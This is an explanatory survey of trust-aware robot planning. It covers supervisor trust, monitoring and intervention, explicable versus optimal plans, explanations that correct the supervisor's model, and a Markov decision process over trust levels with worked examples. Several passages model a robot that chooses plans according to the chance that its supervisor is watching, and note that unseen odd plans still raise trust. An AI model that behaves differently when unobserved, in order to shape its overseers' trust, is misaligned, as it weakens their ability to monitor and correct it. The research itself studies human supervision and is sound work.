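# Human trust as a decision layer above robot task planning

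## A person supervising a robot that plans its own tasks

A robot that plans its own tasks starts from a goal, such as bringing coffee to a room, and computes a sequence of actions to reach it. A human supervisor is usually responsible for the result and may watch the robot and stop it, but watching takes time and most supervisors have other work. Researchers in trust-aware planning design robots that choose a plan based partly on how much the supervisor trusts them at that moment. They draw on automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, and on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

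*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) turns this situation into a ten-round game. In each round, a participant supervises a robot on a grid map and first chooses whether to watch the robot or label images for extra points. In one round, the robot has to bring coffee to a room. The lowest-cost route on the supervisor's map costs 12, while the robot's map has a route that costs 6 but is impossible on the supervisor's map. The instructions tell participants to expect the shortest path, but warn that the robot may sense or believe something they do not, and that it may be mistaken.

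Suppose the robot sets off on the route that costs 6. The points work out as follows.

| The supervisor... | Robot reaches the goal | Robot would fail |
|---|---|---|
| labels images | 200 | −100 |
| watches and lets it finish | 100 | −200 |
| watches and stops it | 50 | 50 |

Zahedi and Sreedharan assume the robot's map is correct, so the coffee arrives if nobody stops the robot. A supervisor who never looks earns 200 points, while one who looks, sees a route that seems impossible and sensibly presses the stop button earns 50. The team loses 150 points even though nobody made a mistake, given what they knew.

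### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Those two supervisors differ, at least in part, in how much they trust the robot. In *Not so different after all* (1998), Denise Rousseau and colleagues looked for what scholars of different disciplines have in common in their writing on trust within and between firms. They define trust as a psychological state, "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon the positive expectations" one has of another's intentions or behaviour. Zahedi and Sreedharan adopt this definition, which combines an expectation with a vulnerability. The supervisor who labels images expects the coffee to arrive and stands to lose 200 points if it does not.

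In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They call trust an attitude because they worry that anyone who defines it as an intention or a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence.

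For a supervised robot, the two definitions mostly agree. Trust is the supervisor's willingness to be vulnerable to the robot's behaviour because they expect it to do the task well. Trustworthiness is the robot's actual capability.

A supervisor can trust a robot much less or much more than its abilities warrant. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes people clearing a table with a robot that could handle every object on it. Inexperienced participants still stopped it from moving the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. The opposite error is overtrust, where trust exceeds what the robot can do. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as appropriate when the probability the supervisor assigns to the robot doing what they expect equals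 the actual probability.

Reliance, by contrast, is the act of leaving the task to the robot, and trust alone does not determine it. Suppose a supervisor in the game can tell, when watching, which runs will fail, and stops only those. Under the scoring above, this supervisor does better on average by labelling images whenever the robot's chance of success is over 60%. If the penalty for failure rises from 200 points to 500, that threshold rises to about 82%. A supervisor who puts the robot's chance of success at 70% would therefore do better to label images in the first game and watch the robot in the second, despite trusting it equally in both.

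Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Zahedi and Sreedharan make the stronger assumption that the supervisor's trust determines both how likely the supervisor is to watch and when they would step in. This keeps the model small enough to solve, but it also removes any difference in the model between a supervisor who looks away because of a deadline and one who looks away out of confidence.

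### Monitoring and intervention

Monitoring means watching the robot's plan or its execution, which takes time and attention. Intervention means stopping the robot or taking over from it. People tend to do both less as their trust grows, but the two differ in whom they burden and by how much. In the coffee game, a round of monitoring took about three minutes and kept the person from doing the image labelling, whatever the robot then did. An intervention wastes the steps the robot has already taken and leaves the goal unmet.

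Zahedi and Sreedharan point out that a supervisor can accept vulnerability in two ways. The supervisor can choose not to watch the robot, or can watch, see something unexpected, and let it continue because it may know something the supervisor does not. The robot can follow any route when nobody is watching, but with a patient observer it can follow only some odd routes, perhaps not the oddest.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, describe much the same arrangement, in which a supervisor delegates a task and divides attention between the machine and other duties. They add that the supervisor's trust affects how likely they are to intervene in the short term and whether they rely on the system at all in the long term.

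### How a robot makes a plan

A task planner produces the robot's route through the map. It is a program that finds a sequence of actions reaching the goal of one task. In the planner's model, a state is the set of facts true at some moment, such as "the robot is in the hall" or "the door is locked". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can take it, effects, which are facts that it adds or deletes, and a cost. The model also lists the facts that hold at the start and the facts that make up the goal.

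Suppose a robot has to go from a hall through a locked door into a room, and the key is in the hall. Each action has a cost of 1.

1. *Take the key.* Precondition: robot and key are both in the hall. Effect: the robot has the key.
2. *Unlock the door.* Precondition: the robot is in the hall and has the key. Effect: the door is no longer locked.
3. *Enter the room.* Precondition: the robot is in the hall and the door is not locked. Effect: the robot is in the room and no longer in the hall.

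These three actions in this order are a plan, because each one's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. The plan costs 3. In general, if $\pi$ is a sequence of actions and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model,

$$C(\pi,\mathcal{M})=\begin{cases}\sum_{a\in\pi}c_a & \text{if } \pi \text{ reaches the goal in } \mathcal{M}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_a$ is the cost of action $a$. The planner searches for the sequence with the lowest cost, which is the optimal plan. Zahedi and Sreedharan used an existing planner, Fast Downward, with a search method that always extends the most promising partial plan first. It ranks partial plans by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. As long as that estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the search returns a cheapest plan.

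Now suppose the robot's sensors show that someone has already unlocked the door. In the robot's model, the optimal plan is to enter the room, at a cost of 1. The supervisor still believes the door is locked, so in the supervisor's model the same plan has infinite cost, because the precondition of its only action is false. In this simpler version of the coffee case, the robot and the supervisor agree about the goal and about what counts as a good plan, but disagree about one fact.

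The two models can also differ in the preconditions of an action rather than in the map. In another of Zahedi and Sreedharan's examples, an astronaut on Mars supervises a rover and wrongly believes that it must empty its store before collecting a new sample, so the astronaut expects a longer plan than the rover needs. Zahedi and Sreedharan give the robot both its own model and the supervisor's, so it can work out in advance which of its plans will look strange. This assumption is generous, because a robot in a real workplace would have to find out what its supervisor believes.

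### Decisions whose results depend on chance

A plan of this kind rests on the assumption that every action does what the model lists. People are less predictable. The same odd route may cost the robot its supervisor's trust on Monday and go unnoticed on Tuesday, when the supervisor is labelling images. For repeated decisions with uncertain results, researchers commonly use a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of:

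- a set of states
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$
- a cost $C(s,a)$ for each action in each state
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a cost that falls $n$ steps in the future to $\gamma^n$ of its size

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the lowest expected discounted cost, $V(s)$, which satisfies

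$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The cost of being in a state is the immediate cost of the best action plus the discounted average cost of the states it could lead to.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future costs count in a decision made today. Suppose a delivery robot has either good wheels or worn ones. A day's work costs 2 with good wheels, which stay good, and 6 with worn wheels. On any day with worn wheels, the owner can instead pay 10 for the work and a repair together, and the repair succeeds with probability 0.8. At $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted cost is 60 if the robot runs on worn wheels forever and about 30 if the owner pays for repairs until one works. At $\gamma=0.5$, the totals are 12 and 12.9, so the owner should not repair the wheels. Repair becomes the better choice when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.56. The same calculation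 applies when the state is a supervisor's trust, where a higher cost today is justified only if it leads to large enough savings after discounting.

A robot cannot observe its supervisor's trust directly. When part of the state is hidden, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the robot has to act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part. Suppose the robot starts by assuming that its supervisor is equally likely to be trusting or distrustful, and that when it attempts a certain risky action, trusting supervisors step in 10% of the time and distrustful ones 60%. If the supervisor lets the action pass, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a trusting supervisor from 50% to about 69%. If the supervisor steps in, that probability falls to about 14%.

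POMDPs are much harder to solve because the policy has to give an action for every belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. The robot can also choose an action partly for what the supervisor's response will reveal about their trust. Chen and colleagues treat trust as hidden, and so does *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), where a supervisor may take over because of low trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan avoid the difficulty by assuming that the robot can read the trust level directly, for instance from a short questionnaire after each task.

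### From process control to robot planning

Trust entered models of supervision through industrial plants, well before people had robots that planned their own tasks to supervise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with the human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions. Thomas Sheridan had already suggested in 1975, according to Lee and See, that trust might govern relations between people and automation as it does relations among people, but this trust had not yet been measured.

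*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a simulated process-control task. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. They based their trust ratings mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered those ratings, even one that didn't affect the whole system's performance. This last result applies to the coffee robot, whose odd route looks like incompetence but does no harm.

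Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, measured the link between trust and use. Operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand parts of it to three automatic controllers. A time-series model of trust, self-confidence, and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of the controllers. The fit is strong, but it reflects all three factors rather than trust alone. Lee also found that a fault affected trust over several trials, and that operators checked untrusted automation more often.

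In all of this work the researchers modelled the operator, but the machine took no account of anyone's trust. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's *OPTIMo* (2015) estimates a person's trust while the robot works, using the robot's performance, the person's interventions and their occasional feedback. Chen and colleagues then used an estimate of trust to help determine what the robot does next.

Zahedi and Sreedharan object that most of these earlier approaches score a task only as a success or a failure. Under that scoring, the coffee run is a success if the supervisor is labelling images and a failure if the supervisor watches and stops it, but the record doesn't include the reason for the difference. To explain it, a model needs the plan that the supervisor expected.

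### Two levels of decision

Zahedi and Sreedharan therefore split the robot's decision-making into two levels. The upper level, the trust layer, is an MDP that selects a kind of plan for each task based on the supervisor's current trust. It might select an explicable plan, which matches what the supervisor expects, or the optimal plan, which has the lowest cost in the robot's own model. The lower level, the task planner, chooses every individual action, such as which corridor to take and when to pick up the cup. In the coffee task, the planner works out both the route with a cost of 12 and the route with a cost of 6, and the trust layer picks between them. The trust layer doesn't need a map to do this, only each route's cost, how far each departs from the supervisor's expectation, and how likely the supervisor is to be watching. Tasks are assumed to be independent, so only the supervisor's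 trust carries over from one to the next.

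## The plans a supervised robot can choose between

The trust layer can choose only among plans the task planner has produced. To produce more than one sensible plan for the same task, the planner needs two models: the robot's own, $\mathcal{M}^R$, and the one the supervisor believes the robot has, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$. They can differ in any part, including the goal. The optimal plan comes from the robot's model. For the expected plan, $\pi^E$, researchers usually take the plan that is optimal in the supervisor's model, assuming that the supervisor plans as well as a computer does.

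### Two plans for a Mars rover

The Mars rover in Zahedi and Sreedharan's example can carry several samples at once, but its supervisor believes it must empty its store before collecting each new one. Its task is to report metal readings from waypoint 3, where it starts, and waypoint 0.

| Step | Plan the supervisor expects | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample metal at waypoint 3 | Sample metal at waypoint 3 |
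| 2 | Report the reading | Report the reading |
| 3 | Drive to waypoint 0 | Drive to waypoint 0 |
| 4 | Drop the first sample | Sample metal at waypoint 0 |
| 5 | Sample metal at waypoint 0 | Drive back to waypoint 3 |
| 6 | Drive back to waypoint 3 | Report the reading |
| 7 | Report the reading | |

Every action costs 1, so the expected plan costs 7 and the optimal plan costs 6. In the supervisor's model, the optimal plan fails at its fourth action because the store is still full, so the plan's cost is infinite. The rover can carry out either plan because it reports the first reading before it drops the first sample.

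The gap is much wider in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017), from which Zahedi and Sreedharan adapted their example. The observer in that paper is a Martian who learned about the rover by spying on an older version of it. The Martian thinks the rover must collect and report soil and rock samples at a spot before taking a picture there. Once in position, the rover needs one action to take the picture, but the Martian expects six.

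### Scoring a plan against expectations

The explicability score of a plan $\pi$ is minus its distance from the expected plan:

$$E(\pi)=-\delta(\pi^E,\pi).$$

A common choice of distance is the difference in cost, with both plans priced in the supervisor's model:

$$\delta(\pi^E,\pi)=C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R_h)-C(\pi^E,\mathcal{M}^R_h).$$

A plan scores 0 if it has the same cost as the expected plan in the supervisor's model. In one of the grid-map tasks from Zahedi and Sreedharan's user study, the expected route has a cost of 13 on the supervisor's map and the robot's optimal route has a cost of 19, so the optimal route scores −6. The rover's optimal plan and the optimal routes in the other three grid-map tasks score minus infinity because they are impossible in the supervisor's model.

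One weakness of the cost difference is that it gives the same score to a rover that skips one step and a rover that drives off in the wrong direction. A distance that counted the actions found in only one of the two plans would put the rover's plans one action apart. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) instead has people score a robot's plans, then trains a regression model to predict those scores from several measures of how far each plan is from the expected one.

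Zahedi and Sreedharan's evaluation doesn't really test the score. They describe the score as minus the cost difference from the optimal plan in the *robot's* model. Taken literally, this reverses the ranking, giving the rover's optimal plan a perfect 0 and the expected plan −1. The mistake doesn't affect their results, because they set by hand the only quantity that depends on the score, the chance that a watching supervisor's trust holds steady. They set it to 1 for the explicable plan and 0 for the optimal plan, so their results cover only two extreme kinds of plan.

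### From the explicable plan to the optimal plan

Suppose the planner looks for the cheapest plan the robot can execute whose distance from the expected plan is at most $d$:

$$c(d)=\min\{\,C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R) : \delta(\pi^E,\pi)\le d\,\}.$$

The planner finds the perfectly explicable plan, if there is one, when $d=0$, and the optimal plan when $d$ has no limit. Limits in between can produce a balanced plan, which has a lower cost than the explicable plan and departs less from expectations than the optimal plan. Raising $d$ adds plans to the search without removing any, so the cost of the plan it finds cannot rise. If the cost falls, the tighter limit must have excluded the new plan, so the new plan departs further from expectations.

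Sometimes no plan satisfies $d=0$, because the robot cannot do what the supervisor expects. In other cases it can, but the expected plan has a far higher cost than the optimal one. In the grid-map task whose optimal route has a cost of 19, the expected route has a cost of 500 on the robot's map.

Chakraborti and colleagues measured the trade-off in a mock search-and-reconnaissance game. Their 27 participants looked at a robot's planned route on a map, judged whether it was optimal, and could pay a few points for an explanation. The average figures were:

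| Kind of plan | Cost in the robot's model | Facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 16 | none |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Optimal | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Acting as expected takes the robot almost three times as much effort. Participants asked for explanations of balanced and optimal plans at similar rates, since both looked suboptimal on their maps. They asked about explicable plans less often, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the game's penalties, which encouraged caution, and to people not being optimal planners. The comparison is rough, with only 25 balanced and 40 explicable cases, but it suggests that a compromise plan can take extra effort without looking any less odd, and that a score of 0 doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will accept the plan without asking for an explanation.

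### Correcting the supervisor's model

The robot can also keep the plan that is optimal in its own model and change what the supervisor expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections, $\varepsilon$, to the supervisor's model. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model $\mathcal{M}^R_h+\varepsilon$. A list of every difference between the robot's model and the supervisor's is always complete, but usually far too long. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan optimal in the corrected model.

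For the metal-sampling task, the rover only needs to tell the supervisor that it can sample metal without an empty store. The supervisor can then see that the six-step plan works. The corrected model has no shorter plan, because its remaining errors only add restrictions, and the task takes six steps even without those restrictions. The rover does not need to correct the supervisor's other mistakes, which are about soil, rock and pictures.

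Explaining has its own cost, which Zahedi and Sreedharan add to the cost of carrying out the plan:

$$C_e(\langle\varepsilon,\pi\rangle)=C(\varepsilon)+C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R).$$

Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, count the corrections and note that a designer could give each one a different cost. If a correction has a cost of 1, the rover's explained plan has a total cost of 7, the same as the plan the supervisor expected. In the coffee task, the robot's own route saves 6, so explaining is worthwhile if its cost is below 6. A real supervisor would also remember the explanation, so the rover could save a step on every later trip. Zahedi and Sreedharan's model leaves out this benefit because it treats tasks as independent.

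The robot can combine explicable planning with explanation. In a rescue scenario from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot has to photograph part of a damaged building, and its commander has a map from before the disaster. Rubble blocks the route that the commander expects. The most explicable plan is to clear some rubble and take a similar route, but the robot still has to explain one correction to the map. Going through a newly opened gap takes less effort but requires three corrections.

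To choose among such combinations, Chakraborti and colleagues minimise

$$|\varepsilon|+\alpha\,\big|C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R)-C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}\big|,$$

where $|\varepsilon|$ is the number of corrections, $C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}$ is the cost of the optimal plan, and the designer sets the weight $\alpha$. The plan must also be optimal in the corrected model. If the averages from their game described a single task, the three totals would be 2.5 for the optimal plan, $1+3\alpha$ for the balanced one and $10.5\alpha$ for the explicable one. The robot would choose the explicable plan for $\alpha$ below about 0.13, the optimal plan above 0.5, and the balanced plan in between.

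A weight like this doesn't limit how much the robot may sacrifice to look normal. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023) describe a robot arm that hands a box to a person. The person expects it at the nearer of two spots, where the arm might tip over a cup. If the cup is full, the spill could cause an electric shock, but the person may not be able to see whether it is. Hanni and colleagues therefore have the robot do what the person expects only if its expected return, which measures reward rather than cost, stays above a set fraction of the best it could achieve. The robot calculates both returns using its own model.

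Finding a good explanation is slow. The search starts from the supervisor's model and changes one fact at a time, and each change creates a new planning problem. In Chakraborti and colleagues' rover problems, the search took between 1 and 8 seconds when the models differed in two facts, and between 53 seconds and almost 18 minutes when they differed in ten. One bartending problem with ten differences took over an hour and a half. A robot that knows its tasks in advance can do this search beforehand, as Zahedi and Sreedharan assume.

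Caglar and colleagues point out that further true information can undo a short explanation. If the supervisor hears about a new precondition but not about the action that satisfies it, a plan that had looked optimal may look impossible again. A monotonic explanation, which no later correction can overturn, avoids this but may have to be longer.

Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot explains itself before it starts. In *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), the robot instead explains itself as part of the plan, either through messages or through ordinary actions that also inform the observer. For example, if a supervisor believes a door is locked, the robot could push it open where the supervisor can see.

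### What the trust layer receives

For each task, Zahedi and Sreedharan give the trust layer four options: the explicable plan, the optimal plan, the optimal plan with a minimally complete explanation, and the optimal plan with a partial explanation that makes it less surprising. Their experiments use only the first two. The trust layer needs to know each option's cost, its explicability score, and the point at which a watching supervisor would probably stop it. For the metal-sampling task, the main options look like this:

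| | Explicable plan | Optimal plan | Optimal plan, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 7 | 6 | 6 plus the explanation |
| Explicability score | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| First surprising action | none | fourth | none |

The cost of an interrupted plan depends on where the supervisor stops it. If the supervisor stops the rover just before its second sample, the rover has incurred a cost of 3 and sent one of its two readings. Zahedi and Sreedharan add a penalty to this cost for the unmet goal.

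A more trusting supervisor might let the rover continue past the fourth action, so the stopping point depends on both trust and the plan. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that a supervisor will intervene earlier when they trust the robot less or when the plan is stranger. They give the robot a ready-made mapping from trust level and plan to stopping point. Someone would have to estimate it from real supervisors before a robot could use it at work.

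### What the robot has to know in advance

The robot also needs a correct model of its task, but the hardest requirement is knowing the supervisor's model, since every score and explanation depends on it. Suppose the rover's supervisor has read about the larger store, but the rover doesn't know this. The rover drops its first sample because it wrongly believes the supervisor expects it to. The supervisor now expects the six-step plan, so the seven-step plan scores −1, and the extra step makes the rover look slightly incompetent.

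Recent work relaxes this requirement but does not remove it. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), the robot still needs a model of the person, but the model can be approximate. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) has a chapter on acquiring such models, including when the robot is uncertain about the person's model or starts from a prototypical user. A rover unsure whether its supervisor knows about the larger store could mention it anyway, though this would sometimes mean telling people what they already know.

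Another approach is to learn what people expect without writing down their model. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) replaces the known model with a reward function that represents the user's expectations. A robot could learn this function by asking people which of two behaviours they expect more, though in the paper's tests the function is supplied. The method limits safety risks both during and after learning, which matters if the robot has to try out behaviours to find out how they work.

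A language model might also stand in for the supervisor. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a model receives a description of a robot that tucks in its arms, crouches, picks up a block and carries it away, and has to predict whether a human observer would expect this behaviour. One version of the prompt adds that the observer cannot see the robot. A useful stand-in must account for such details, because its answer has to reflect what a particular person knows, not only whether the plan is sensible.

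Even a well-chosen explanation may fail if the supervisor thinks about the task differently from the robot. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) makes this point about non-expert users, whose models of the task can differ greatly from the robot's. When the explanation is missing or insufficient, they interpret the robot's plan through their own model, and the robot may wrongly predict what will surprise them.

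## Trust levels as states of a higher decision problem

The task planner finds an explicable plan and an optimal plan for each task, and the robot must choose between them whenever its supervisor assigns a task. For a single task, the robot would only weigh the explicable plan's lower efficiency against the risk of an interruption. Over a series of tasks, a strange plan can also lower the supervisor's trust, which leads to more monitoring and more interruptions later. Zahedi and Sreedharan call their trust layer a meta-MDP because it reasons about planning problems instead of solving them.

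### States and actions

The states are $k$ trust levels, $s_1$ to $s_k$, from least to most trusting. Zahedi and Sreedharan use four, dividing a questionnaire score between 0 and 1 into quarters. Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, explains that using a few discrete levels keeps the decision problem compact, but coarse levels can lose a lot of information. For example, a supervisor whose score rises from 0.26 to 0.49 stays at level 2, but a further rise to 0.51 moves them to level 3.

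Each trust level also has its own fixed task, which the robot knows in advance, because a supervisor may set up a curriculum that gives the robot different work as trust grows. This simplification has a large effect on the results.

The robot has three actions: follow the explicable plan, the balanced plan or the optimal plan. An optimal plan with a complete explanation counts as explicable, and one with a partial explanation counts as balanced. The robot chooses once per task and follows that plan until it finishes the task or the supervisor stops it.

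### How trust moves between levels

An explicable plan raises trust by one level with certainty, whether or not the supervisor watches. If trust is already at the top level, it stays there.

For any other plan $\pi$, the result depends on the monitoring rate $\omega(i)$, the probability that a supervisor at level $i$ watches the task. It also depends on $h(\pi)$, the probability that a supervisor who does watch keeps the same level of trust. The three transition probabilities are

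$$P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,\pi)=1-\omega(i),$$
$$P(s_i\mid s_i,\pi)=\omega(i)\,h(\pi),$$
$$P(s_{i-1}\mid s_i,\pi)=\omega(i)\,\big(1-h(\pi)\big).$$

Suppose a supervisor at trust level 2 watches 63.8% of tasks, and the robot follows a balanced plan with $h=0.5$. Trust rises with probability 0.362, stays the same with probability 0.319 and falls with probability 0.319. At the top level, trust cannot rise, so the probability of rising is added to the probability of staying the same. At the bottom level, trust presumably stays the same when it would otherwise fall.

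Zahedi and Sreedharan require only that $h$ never falls as the explicability score improves. They suggest a Boltzmann distribution, which makes the probability shrink exponentially as the score gets worse.

Under these rules, a supervisor who never watches the robot and later learns that it reached its goal always gains trust, however odd the route was. The optimal plan can therefore build trust too, as long as nobody sees it. Watching a plan with a score of 0 always raises trust, but watching one with a score just below 0 can at best leave trust unchanged. This puts balanced plans at a disadvantage, since in practice a supervisor who watches a slightly unusual plan succeed would presumably gain some trust in the robot.

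The assumption that trust always rises after an explicable plan is also optimistic. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), which uses only two trust states, estimates that a successful delivery moves a person from low to high trust with probability 0.21.

### What each choice costs

The cost of a plan also depends on whether the supervisor watches, so Zahedi and Sreedharan use an average:

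$$C(s_i,\pi)=\big(1-\omega(i)\big)\,C_e(\pi)+\omega(i)\,C_w(\pi).$$

$C_e(\pi)$ is the cost of carrying out the whole plan, including any explanation, and $C_w(\pi)$ is the cost when the supervisor watches. For an explicable plan the two are equal, because the supervisor has no reason to step in. For any other plan, Zahedi and Sreedharan expect the supervisor to stop the robot at some point, so $C_w$ is the cost of an interrupted run, including the penalty. Averaging the two costs avoids adding a state for whether someone is watching. It doesn't change the best policy, because the best policy in an MDP depends only on expected costs.

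As in any MDP, the robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost. Trust matters only through its effect on the cost of later tasks.

Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest that a designer can use the discount factor $\gamma$ to control how aggressively the robot pursues trust, with less discounting leading to faster gains in trust. This relies on their expectation that higher trust generally comes with better expected values.

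### A worked example with four levels

The plan costs below come from Zahedi and Sreedharan's user study, and its participants' choices supplied the monitoring rates. The four tasks are the grid-map ones, where most actions cost 1 but clearing or crossing rubble costs between 4 and 245. We assume that $\gamma=0.5$, and that a supervisor who watches an optimal plan always stops it and loses one level of trust, so $h=0$. For illustration, we set the total cost of a stopped run, $K$, to either 20 or 100, and for simplicity we use the same value at all four trust levels.

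At level 3, the optimal plan costs 8 if nobody watches and $K$ if somebody does. With $K=20$, its expected cost is $0.477\times 8+0.523\times 20\approx 14.3$. The same calculation for the other levels gives the expected cost of the current task alone:

| Trust level | Monitoring rate | Explicable plan | Optimal plan, unwatched | Optimal plan, expected, K = 20 | Optimal plan, expected, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
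| 1 | 0.721 | 8 | 6 | 16.1 | 73.8 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 12 | 6 | 14.9 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 17 | 8 | 14.3 | 56.1 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 500 | 19 | 19.2 | 37.9 |

Now take $K=20$ and consider the policy of being explicable at levels 1 and 2 and optimal at levels 3 and 4. Writing $V_i$ for the total discounted cost from level $i$, the four costs have to satisfy

$$V_1=8+0.5\,V_2$$
$$V_2=12+0.5\,V_3$$
$$V_3=14.276+0.5\,(0.477\,V_4+0.523\,V_2)$$
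$$V_4=19.233+0.5\,(0.767\,V_4+0.233\,V_3)$$

The solution is $V_1\approx 21.5$, $V_2\approx 27.1$, $V_3\approx 30.2$ and $V_4\approx 36.9$.

To check that this policy is the best one, change the choice at one level for the current task, follow the policy afterwards, and see whether the total cost falls. At level 2, for instance, the optimal plan would cost $14.932+0.5\,(0.362\times 30.157+0.638\times 21.539)\approx 27.3$, slightly more than 27.1. None of the four changes helps, so no other policy does better. For $K=100$, the same method gives explicable plans at levels 1 to 3 and the optimal plan only at level 4. The total discounted costs are as follows, with the better choice in bold:

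| Trust level | Explicable, K = 20 | Optimal, K = 20 | Explicable, K = 100 | Optimal, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **21.5** | 27.6 | **27.2** | 88.9 |
| 2 | **27.1** | 27.3 | **38.3** | 84.2 |
| 3 | 35.4 | **30.2** | **52.7** | 83.2 |
| 4 | 518.4 | **36.9** | 535.7 | **71.4** |

In their user study, Zahedi and Sreedharan gave the robot the policy with two explicable levels and two optimal ones. In this example, that policy is best only when the penalty for a stopped run is between about 19.6 and 30.9. With a lower penalty the robot should switch to the optimal plan at level 2, and with a higher one it should wait until level 4. The choice at level 2 is especially sensitive to small changes in the inputs. With $K=20$ and the slightly different monitoring rates reported in Zahedi's dissertation (0.673, 0.628, 0.565 and 0.282), the explicable plan is still better at level 2, but by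 only about 0.01.

At level 4, the robot would choose the explicable plan only if $K$, the penalty for an unmet goal when a run is stopped, were more than about 2,300. For any smaller $K$, it would accept a 23% chance of leaving the job undone. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the supervisor wants the coffee moved, and $K$ has to reflect this because nothing else in the model does.

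### Trust and task difficulty pull apart

The expected cost in this example rises with trust, from 21.5 starting at level 1 to 36.9 starting at level 4. The supervisor watches much less often at level 4, but the task there costs at least 19, compared with at least 6 at level 1. Because the design pairs higher trust with harder work, the rise in expected cost doesn't isolate the value of trust or show that trust is harmful.

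As a result, the robot in the example chooses the explicable plan despite its effect on trust, not as an investment in trust. At level 2 with $K=20$, the explicable plan saves about 2.9 on the current task because it avoids the risk of an interruption. But it also moves the robot up to harder tasks for certain, which adds about 2.7 to the discounted future cost. A robot that ignored the future would make the same choice at every level, for both values of $K$.

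Making the robot more patient has the opposite effect from what Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest. With $K=20$, once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.52, the robot should use the optimal plan at level 2. At $\gamma=0.9$, it should be explicable only at level 1. A patient robot puts more weight on avoiding the high-cost tasks at the highest trust level, so it has less reason to earn the trust that leads to them.

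Giving the robot the same task at every level removes the problem. Suppose the task is always the coffee run. The explicable plan costs 12, the optimal plan costs 6, and a stopped run costs 17. With the same monitoring rates and $\gamma=0.5$, the best policy is explicable at levels 1 to 3 and optimal at level 4. The total costs from levels 1 to 4 are 23.2, 22.5, 20.9 and 17.8, so they now fall as trust rises.

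In this version, looking ahead changes the robot's choice. At level 3, the optimal plan has an expected cost of 11.75 for the current task and the explicable plan has an expected cost of 12, so a robot that considered only this task would choose the optimal plan. Over the whole series, however, the explicable plan leads to a total of 20.9 and the optimal plan to 21.9, so it is worth accepting a slightly higher cost now to reach level 4. The advantage depends on how quickly trust grows. If every successful task raised trust with probability 0.21, the figure from the delivery study, the explicable plan would still be better at level 3, but by about 0.2 instead of 1.0.

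A curriculum may well be realistic, since people give harder work to those they trust. But to measure the value of trust itself, a designer has to let task difficulty and trust vary separately.

### The rover policy and the ablations

For the Mars rover, Zahedi and Sreedharan set the monitoring rates for the four trust levels by hand at 1, 0.74, 0.49 and 0.24, and gave each level a different set of readings and pictures for the rover to report. The best policy was to be explicable at the first three levels and follow the optimal plan at the top level. They explain that a supervisor who sees one of these optimal plans is certain to lose trust, because the plan is impossible in the supervisor's model. Starting from the lowest level, the best policy had an expected value of −179.34, against −415.89 for a rover that was always explicable. The values are negative costs, so the best policy's expected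 cost was less than half as high.

The two rovers behave identically until they reach the top level, so the whole difference of about 237 comes from what they do afterwards. An always-explicable rover is also a rather easy baseline to beat, because it never uses the trust it has earned. In the four-level example with $K=20$, always being explicable has a cost of 143.3 from level 1, of which 125 comes from repeating the fourth task at a cost of 500. The best policy reduces the total to 21.5, but always following the optimal plan already reduces it to 31.9.

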